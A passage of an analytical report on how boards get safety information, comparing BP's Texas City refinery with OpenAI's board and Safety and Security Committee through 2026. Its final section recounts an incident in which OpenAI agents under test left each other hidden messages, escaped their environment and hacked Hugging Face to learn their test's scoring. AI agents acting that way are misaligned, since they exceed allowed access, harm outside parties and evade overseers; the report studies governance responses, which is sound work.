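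The reported count is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. A fall in the count shows that a site has become safer only if that share has stayed roughly constant, and the bonus gives everyone a reason to report less.

Some incidents at Texas City also seem to have gone unreported. The refinery's 2005 safety plan listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a risk, and the team that investigated the 2004 fire concluded that incentives at the refinery "may encourage hiding mistakes". Three of the eight earlier incidents involving the drum and stack that overflowed in 2005 appeared in no BP database. Bonuses were probably not the only cause, because in 2004 the refinery's manager had also stepped up punishment for breaking safety rules, and staff told consultants that they felt blamed when they got hurt.

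But removing the consequences can do damage too. BP took the completion of safety fixes out of the bonus formula in 2003, and the refinery's process safety manager said the completion rate had fallen since. People had evidently completed more fixes, or at least recorded more as complete, when their pay depended on it. The consultants found a lot of box-ticking at Texas City, so some of the fixes counted in the 95% may not have been made.

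It is probably better to attach consequences to things that managers control and an outsider can check, such as whether someone inspected a valve by the due date. Serious accidents can count as well, since they are hard to conceal. The number of reports that workers file should never affect anyone's pay, and if it falls sharply, the board should ask why before praising anyone for the drop.

### What a summary leaves out

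Even well-chosen indicators cover only what someone has thought to count. At Texas City nobody was counting how often workers overfilled the tower, although the refinery's computers had recorded it. In more than three-quarters of the startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge, and in nearly half it had stayed there for more than an hour. The operators did not report this and the managers never looked it up. The process safety group had planned to track breaches of operating limits but had not started, so no summary sent to the board could have included a count of the overfills.

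When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board published its findings, it called on the directors of oil and chemical companies to "examine every detail" of their process safety programmes. This is a serious objection to giving directors a short list of indicators, but they cannot literally examine every detail. The Texas City refinery alone made between 1,500 and 2,000 changes a year that needed a safety review, and in 2004 its staff filed 48,000 observations of how their colleagues worked, few of which related to explosions.

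A board can instead have someone pick a few raw records at random and read them in full. If the level went above the gauge in three-quarters of startups, the chance that four picked at random would all look normal is about 1 in 256. Sampling can catch bad habits like this, which would have been enough at Texas City, but it is much worse at finding rare faults. If one record in twenty shows a problem, a sample of ten has only a 40% chance of including one.

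Managers shouldn't choose the sample, and whoever reads it has to know what a normal refinery startup looks like. No BP director had a background in refinery operations or process safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP appoint a director who did. The Baker Panel wanted the board to hire an independent monitor for at least five years, who would report to the board annually on whether BP was carrying out the panel's recommendations.

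Directors can also talk to the staff. In late 2004 the refinery hired consultants from the Telos Group, who surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They wrote that they had never seen such "intensity of worry" about a catastrophe among the people "closest to the valve". Workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts". A director who spent a day with the operators, without their managers, could have heard similar concerns. Lawyers for Boeing's directors cited factory visits, but these are a weaker check if management chooses whom the directors meet.

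A handful of conversations can also mislead a director, because the people most willing to talk may have a grievance about something else. That is a reason to check what they say against the records. At Texas City, the survey, the leak counts and the startup data all supported the same conclusion.

Sampling can also make the records it depends on less reliable. If directors punish an operator for what they find in a log, other operators will start writing their logs with the directors in mind. The board should use the sample to check whether management's summary was honest and, if it wasn't, raise that with the executives who signed it.

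## OpenAI before November 2023: what the directors were not told

OpenAI's directors seem to have had no regular safety report, whereas BP's got one every year. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

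The board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit had six members by then. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat. Three directors ran the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever voted with the three outside directors to dismiss Altman.

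The board had full legal power over the company, but in their public accounts the outside directors do not describe having their own staff, a schedule for safety reports or a source of information independent of management.

Most of the sworn evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission. His lawyers had a strong incentive to make Altman look dishonest. The jury did not decide whether Altman was dishonest, because it found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

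Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* includes extracts from the depositions, the sworn answers that witnesses gave before the trial. In one, McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the dismissal, but she mostly answered "yes" to a lawyer's description of each. Her answers are good evidence of what worried the directors, but weaker evidence of exactly what Altman said or knew.

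### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, reports that she repeated this under oath and said it hadn't surprised her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things".

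Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of warning. She is close to Musk, whose lawyers represented her, and her answers in court sometimes differed from those in her deposition. It also can't literally have been the entire board, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors and knew about the launch. But she supports Toner on the main point, that the outside directors did not know about it beforehand.

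Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied to Toner and McCauley in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that ChatGPT had begun as a research project and ran on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months. Managers may therefore not have thought the launch worth mentioning, but this doesn't contradict Toner.

An otherwise sensible rule requiring management to tell the directors about new models could have missed ChatGPT, because ChatGPT offered an existing model to a new audience. The directors had seen a demonstration of GPT-4, a much stronger model, in the summer before ChatGPT's release. The directors needed a calendar of planned releases that listed new products and new groups of users as well as new models.

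### Who owned the Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests outside investors' money in young AI companies. Toner testified that other guests at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it had conflicts of interest with OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board to find out, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned that Altman owned the fund.

Toner objected that Altman had presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had temporarily put the OpenAI Startup Fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to set it up, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. He gave up ownership that year.

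The two sides disagree about whether Altman stood to gain, and legal ownership doesn't settle that. But the directors could not judge this without knowing he was the owner. They would have learned that from an annual declaration of interests, checked by a lawyer against company registrations. Altman said in his 2025 deposition that OpenAI has a conflicts committee that tracks his investments.

The fund mattered to the directors mainly because it made them wonder what else Altman had left out. It had little to do with the safety of any model.

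### What the joint safety board had approved

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to review models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors and fairly new to the work. Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, and that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", so nobody had a settled way to test them.

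One of McCauley's six incidents was Altman's statement that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told the directors this in late 2022, Toner asked for proof, and it turned out that the safety board had approved only one.

A later incident concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go to the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. When asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. McCauley identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and said the directors had seen screenshots "to that effect".

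This is probably the best-supported of the disputed items, because Murati took part in the conversation, checked it with someone else and later swore to it. Her account doesn't prove that Altman lied, since he may have misunderstood a lawyer or remembered advice about a different model. Murati called her criticism of him "completely management related".

Either way, the directors relied on the chief executive to tell them what a review panel had decided. The panel could have sent them its decisions directly, with one line for each model or feature giving the date, the result and any conditions. Toner would then have seen that two of the three approvals were missing without asking. If the lawyers thought a model was exempt from review, they could have said so in writing and copied the directors.

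### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote to Altman that the test had used GPT-4 before the safety board approved it. They added that Microsoft first denied this, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

People still dispute what Altman should have told the directors about the test, but nobody now seems to dispute that it took place. McCauley agreed under oath that Altman's failure to disclose it was one of the six incidents. In Hagey's account, neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, and the outside directors found out by chance when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway afterward.

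In Altman's defence, Microsoft ran the test, and it apparently did little or no harm. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, said at the trial that she thought the breach was low-risk but mattered because a developer needs reliable procedures in place before its models become more dangerous.

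The testimony doesn't make clear when Altman learned of the test. If he knew before the meeting, he left out something important. If he didn't, an employee in the hallway knew more about a safety breach than the chief executive, which would arguably be worse for the company. An escalation rule would have covered both cases by requiring whoever discovered that a model had reached users without approval to tell the directors within a few days.

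### The formal safety processes

According to *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024), Toner also complained more broadly that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. She said this made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes were working.

She gave no examples with this statement. She was probably referring to the GPT-4 features, GPT-4 Turbo and perhaps the test in India, in which case the complaint is not separate evidence against Altman. Altman said in May 2024 that he disagreed "respectfully, but very significantly" with her recollection of events.

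Her complaint does describe a different gap, though. A director who learns that one review didn't happen still doesn't know whether others were missed too. She needs to know how many releases there were, how many were reviewed first, and who approved the exceptions. An internal auditor could have worked this out in 2022 by comparing a list of releases with the safety board's decisions, without better methods for testing models.

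The directors' concern also didn't depend on whether any model was dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as a paid expert on nonprofit governance. Piedmont Exedra reported his view that a board can't accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and falsely saying that none was required, even if the model later turns out to be safe. Schizer assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts. But his reasoning is sound, because nobody can be confident that a model is safe until someone has reviewed it.

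### How the evidence finally arrived

Toner testified that Altman's dismissal began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about him. Sutskever had been thinking about these concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The outside directors asked him to collect screenshots, and he compiled a 52-page memo.

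Most of the screenshots came from Murati. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever acknowledged that he had believed some of what she told him without checking it with the other people involved, and said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. He didn't give Altman the memo, because he feared Altman would find a way to make the problem disappear.

This was a poor way for a board to get information. It depended on two senior people who worked for Altman and had to act in secret, and it gave the directors one side of each story. There was also no single decisive document. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who spoke to more than a hundred people for a *New Yorker* investigation, told WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had found an accumulation of small episodes and no "smoking gun".

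Farrow judged Altman less harshly than the harshest critics did. He thought Altman tended to tell different groups what they wanted to hear, and said Altman had talked about being a people pleaser and about having changed. If Farrow is right, the directors could have been badly informed without anyone planning to deceive them.

The outside directors had earlier tried to strengthen the board and had considered several AI safety researchers as new members. Toner testified that Altman had "contributed to us significantly being deadlocked" and generally preferred candidates from commercial start-ups. A fast-growing company could reasonably want commercial experience on its board, but the deadlock left the outside directors without another colleague who could judge technical claims about safety.

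Toner also said that in April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down, because Quora had a product that used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had recently agreed that such a conflict was acceptable unless the other company trained its own advanced models, which Quora didn't. Toner suspected that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse because D'Angelo had become more active in overseeing the company, though D'Angelo did have a business interest in the market.

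### How staff and investors reversed the decision

The directors told Microsoft about Altman's dismissal only shortly before announcing it, and gave staff almost no explanation. Microsoft soon offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned.

Many OpenAI employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they held valuable shares and a planned sale would have let them cash some in. In a message to Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that compensating employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion if Sutskever was included. But Campbell signed the letter because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

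Even Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied the evidence, changed sides. Murati testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the directors had not followed a process anyone could trust. Sutskever also signed the letter, and later testified that he thought the company "would be destroyed" without Altman.

The directors could have tried to win over the staff by publishing their reasons, but according to Hagey, they felt unable to give details without exposing Murati as a source. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members* that a company lawyer also warned Toner that the directors could be breaching their legal duties if OpenAI collapsed, which she described as an attempt at intimidation.

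Confidential sources can alert a board to a problem, but the board then needs evidence it can show to other people. If the directors had routinely received the safety board's decisions, they could have pointed to a missing approval without naming anyone. That might not have changed the outcome, since employees with so much at stake might have backed Altman anyway, but it would have given them evidence to weigh against his account.

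### The law firm's review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised the directors for acting in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

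The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and said that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Taylor, by then the board's chairman, repeated this when Toner went public. He and Summers also wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

This finding and McCauley's account can both be true, even though three of the six incidents she confirmed concerned safety reviews. The directors said they couldn't trust what the chief executive told them, including about whether safety reviews had taken place. They did not claim that OpenAI was about to release a dangerous model. In January 2026 Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the directors had not received the information they needed to make sure the company was doing the right thing.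 The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether the reporting was adequate.

Outsiders cannot easily assess the review any further. Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had neither explained how the firm reached its conclusion nor shared its report inside or outside the company, according to The Decoder. McCauley also testified that she had doubted Taylor's impartiality because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. Taylor's favourable view of Altman may still be accurate, because a chief executive who has just lost his job over a lack of candour has good reason to be more open with the next board.

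In a November 2026 interview with The Verge, Toner said that she would "of course" vote to dismiss Altman again (summarised in Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología*, 2026). She also said that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and argued for structures that involve more people. By then OpenAI had a safety committee, announced with Altman as one of its four directors (OpenAI, 2024).

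## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: formal rights to information

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five of OpenAI's technical and policy staff also sat on it. The committee's job was only to advise, and it had 90 days to make safety and security recommendations to the full board. Altman was helping to assess work that he was responsible for as chief executive, though he did not stay on the committee for long.

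Two more directors joined that summer: Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee became independent in September, with Kolter as chair. Altman, Taylor and the five staff were no longer members.

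The committee, along with the full board, could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Company leadership would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, and it would receive regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. It had already reviewed the launch criteria and safety results for one model, o1.

This was a large improvement on 2022, when the outside directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. But much of the information still came from leadership. The committee would also have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, who could raise a problem their managers had left out of a briefing. How well this works depends on who picks the representatives and whether they can speak without their managers in the room.

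### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its operating business into a public benefit corporation. In return for about twenty commitments from OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the commitments, and Delaware's terms are very similar.

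In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. But OpenAI must now tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to those powers, and disputes over the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a series of incidents that he alleged involved a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which did not report whether the suit relies on the memorandum.

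Clause 8 requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions, and the same rule covers everything the SSC's members do in that role. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The rule sets the aim of directors' decisions but doesn't provide them with any information.

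It is also hard to enforce, because nobody can observe a director's motives. The Foundation holds a warrant, a right to extra shares, that pays out if the company's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) raised the concern that the warrant could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. The committee's members know about that money, although Clause 8 forbids them from considering it.

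Clause 9 keeps the SSC within the nonprofit and requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. An approval right is better than a veto for a committee short of information, because directors have to notice a problem before they can use a veto, whereas managers who need approval have to ask for it, presumably with some evidence.

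The extent of this right is unclear, though, because it has to be consistent with "current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI has not published the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that gave the committee its earlier powers. OpenAI also had to send the new contract to the attorney general, but did not have to publish it.

Clause 10 covers access to information. The SSC's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything management regularly sends that board, plus anything else management sends it about safety and security.

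Clause 10 guarantees Kolter only the information that the company's directors get, so if management doesn't tell them about a problem, the clause doesn't require it to tell him. In the earlier example of the faulty monitoring tool, he would have seen the same green square as the directors. Delaware's inspection right for directors may not help him much either, because he isn't a director of the company whose records he would want to read. The other three committee members could use it, since they also sat on the company's board in late 2025.

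Clause 11 lets the SSC require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Without this, management could answer any objection by saying the model had passed its tests. The directors can now act on concerns that the tests don't cover, such as a series of complaints from the safety team.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. The clause mentions only halting releases, but the committee's remit covers "model development and deployment", and a pause in training could count as a safety measure. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so a power to halt only releases would have applied too late to prevent the break-in.

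Clause 13 is probably the most useful for directors who want to check information for themselves. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, models, research and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC could use this clause to borrow an engineer for a month and have her compare raw monitoring logs with the summaries in its meeting papers. But she would still depend on OpenAI's managers for promotion, so the committee would do better to hire its own people for sensitive work.

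Clause 14 required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides the SSC's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. California's wording refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which could mean that an existing director had to give up a seat on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice asked simply for at least two nonprofit directors, including the chair, who don't sit on the company's board.

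Clause 17 requires the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain checked in early September 2026. The clause doesn't require the report to cover the SSC's work, so OpenAI could comply by writing mostly about medical research and charitable grants.

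The attorney general's office also meets regularly with members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee and senior company staff. Nobody from the SSC has to attend, although its chair may know more about safety than anyone else on the nonprofit's board.

### From a test result to the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company makes decisions about dangerous capabilities. Suppose testers find that a new model can break into a well-protected server in one attempt out of five. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews their evidence, judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the SSC oversees these decisions.

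The committee therefore receives the finding last, after people who help run the company have handled it twice. By then "one attempt out of five" may have become "increased cyber capability, safeguards in place". Under an earlier version of the framework, OpenAI's technical team sent the group regular reports summarising the latest evidence, so the group itself was partly working from summaries.

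The directors can protect themselves by reading the advisory group's written recommendation alongside leadership's decision. They will then know if leadership has overruled its own experts, even if no one complains. For the largest risks, they could also ask for the testers' original report.

The latest version of the framework appears to be the one that OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced in April 2025. It is out of date because, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, it describes OpenAI before the restructuring and leaves out the SSC's power to require safety measures. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but no replacement seems to have appeared.

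OpenAI had planned to update the framework before any model reached Critical, its highest capability level, so it had not set out safeguards for such a model. It then rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks before finishing the update. The SSC had no published standard for checking management's claim that Astra's safeguards were good enough. It may have used a private one. If it didn't, management was in effect both setting the standard and judging its own work against it, which an accountability indicator should prevent.

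OpenAI also published a second framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe. Not For Private Gain called it a watered-down version, partly because it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders. OpenAI (2026) had already addressed that kind of concern by saying that the Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law.

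Two later changes could give the committee better material. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The eventual aim is to write safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A director can question a safety case more easily than a set of test scores, because she can ask which step in the argument is weakest. But OpenAI acknowledged that it can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

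OpenAI also now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before public release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" could be loose drafting in a blog post. If it is meant literally, someone in management decides which reviews the directors see, and the committee should find out who.

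### The delays and the two Astra models

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever stopped a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Six months later he had to answer under oath, as a witness in Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain quoted his testimony that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, and that waiting for the information had delayed the model. He also testified that nobody had resisted.

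This is good evidence that the committee does something. Kolter had an interest in making his committee look effective, and OpenAI was defending itself in the case. But inventing delays would have been a serious risk, because colleagues could easily have denied them.

The informal requests may be more revealing than the formal ones. They suggest that directors read the papers closely enough to notice gaps, and that management would rather delay a launch than proceed without an answer. Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what it was worried about. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

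The public record of the Astra decisions contains much less about the SSC. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, which parts of its development it delayed, and why it then considered the model safe enough to release, but never mentions the SSC. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, described the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra, but this does not show how the committee used that power here. Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent safety incidents, and OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about his views.

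The committee presumably reviewed Astra before its release in early September, since its job is to oversee launches. It could usefully have asked about Astra's results in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, in which testers try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in these tests, a clear improvement on the 59% refused by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve.

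OpenAI has other defences behind the model's own refusals, including classifiers that check for misuse. A director would therefore want to know how many of the remaining 8.5% those classifiers caught. She should also ask who wrote the tests, because a model can do well against known tricks and badly against new ones. She could judge the danger to outsiders better from those answers than from the improvement over Sol.

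OpenAI later held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In its November 2026 account, the company used "we" and did not identify who made the decision. The SSC may have ordered the delay, or management may have decided on it and informed the committee afterwards.

The result for the public was the same either way. But if management acted on its own, the episode shows only that OpenAI's managers were cautious that time, and it is weak evidence that the committee would have known enough to stop a release the managers wanted.

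### Staff, overlapping boards and unpublished terms

Not For Private Gain opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, and its 2026 report came from lawyers and campaigners who want tighter control of the company. Some of their judgments go further than their evidence supports. They rated clause 8 "potentially noncompliant" because of OpenAI's safety incidents, but an incident doesn't show that any director put money before the mission. Careless engineering could cause one even if the directors cared only about safety. They also credited the committee, rating OpenAI as compliant with clause 11 based on Kolter's testimony.

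Their complaint about staff is better founded. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the ones it announced were for grants and general operations. It had no chief executive in early September. The SSC's members are part-time directors with other demanding work who oversee a company with thousands of employees. In 2025 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who later worked on the report, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. He raised this months before the incidents of 2026, so OpenAI's critics did not invent the standard in response to them.

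The campaigners also cited testimony from Taylor, who chairs both boards. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The campaigners took this as a sign that OpenAI doesn't see the nonprofit as an overseer. His answer is a little worrying, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a body can oversee safety work without doing research.

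When the campaigners wrote, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. Clause 13 lets the Foundation's board settle any dispute with the company over staff and resources, but this offers less protection if the same people sit on both boards. The company's other shareholders can also remove some of its directors by a two-thirds vote, so a director who sits on both boards could lose the company seat by siding with the mission against investors. Kolter, who has no seat on the company's board, does not face that risk.

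On the other hand, overlap can help directors stay informed. Directors who attend the company's meetings hear about its products, budgets and deadlines, and a completely separate nonprofit board might hear less. The SSC also looks more independent than the board as a whole. Not For Private Gain listed six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Of the four people OpenAI named to the committee in 2024, only D'Angelo was on that list, because of Quora.

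Unpublished terms are mainly a problem for outsiders. Kolter knows what his committee may demand, and so should the attorney general. But when an announcement like *Path to Astra* doesn't mention the SSC, the public can't tell whether the committee had no right to be involved, chose not to act, or acted in private. Not For Private Gain calls for the first annual report to explain when the committee used its powers, how it learned of safety incidents and what resources it has, with figures comparable from year to year. Most of this would reveal very little about OpenAI's technology.

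### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, which was OpenAI's most substantial answer to its critics. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and worked on testing frontier models for the US government. The outside directors of 2023 had tried and failed to recruit someone with this kind of background.

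Christiano appears to be the second nonprofit-only director that the attorneys general wanted, since he has only a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board. He joined before the deadline. The Foundation did not expressly say that he filled this role, but it said that its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these estimates were subjective. He also wrote that the committee's other members, the board and OpenAI's leadership were taking the problem seriously.

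Christiano's appointment helps most with technical judgement. Unlike BP's board, which had no director with a background in process safety, the SSC now has at least two members who can read a model evaluation and see what the testers left out. That makes vague briefings riskier for management. But the appointment adds only one more part-time director. Christiano also kept his government post, where he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He can ask better questions than most directors, but he will still need someone to check the answers.

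Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC's work does not yet meet that standard, because outsiders learned of its two formal requests for delay only when Kolter testified in a lawsuit OpenAI had fought.

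## The Hugging Face incident of 2026: which warnings existed and how far they travelled

In July 2026, nine months after the restructuring, about 700 AI agents escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks. They broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test. By then the SSC could order safety measures, but it depended on others to tell it that something was wrong.

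Before the attack, people at OpenAI had noticed trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. No published account shows that a director heard about any of it.

### Who noticed what

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they concluded | How far the news is known to have travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
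| 12 May | Agents in training began leaving each other messages on a shared server | Apparently nobody at the time | Nowhere |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw this and some of the messages; OpenAI has not published what the team concluded | Not to the leaders who handled the July crash; nothing published about executives or the SSC |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity on the internal network | Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found the message board; on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test | Nothing published beyond the on-call staff |
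| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the server | Responders found that agents had administrator-level control, and took the server offline | The leaders responsible for incident response; nothing published about the SSC |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations | OpenAI has not named who approved this | Nothing published |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | Nowhere |
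| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it | OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe | Nothing published |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate | Responders realised that OpenAI's agents were the attackers | Executives, who then got regular reports; the first public mention of the SSC came on 24 July |

Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that one team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not realise that the message board existed or that the agents' messages mattered.

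The 27 June alert is harder to explain. The responders had found the message board, but eight days later the incident response leaders didn't know about it. The information got lost inside incident response, before anyone had to decide whether to tell a director.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported the on-call staff's decision. That decision was partly excusable because the agents were taking a hacking test, so suspicious network activity could look like the test working normally.

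After the crash, staff treated the problem mainly as a break-in. They closed the route the agents had used, revoked credentials and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board. Within a day of finding the intrusion, OpenAI told the developer of the server's software about the flaw. Companies have reported flaws to suppliers for decades, and security engineers know how to do it. OpenAI seems to have had no similar practice of telling its directors when agents were working together to get round its controls.

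The evaluations restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next day. When Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer. The technical report dates this to 17 July, but Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) points out that this was a week after the event.

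The SSC first appears in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), which quoted a 24 July OpenAI statement that the committee was overseeing the company's review. The committee may have heard about the incident several days earlier. Not For Private Gain wrote that it did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the failures in May and June.

### A warning that did reach executives

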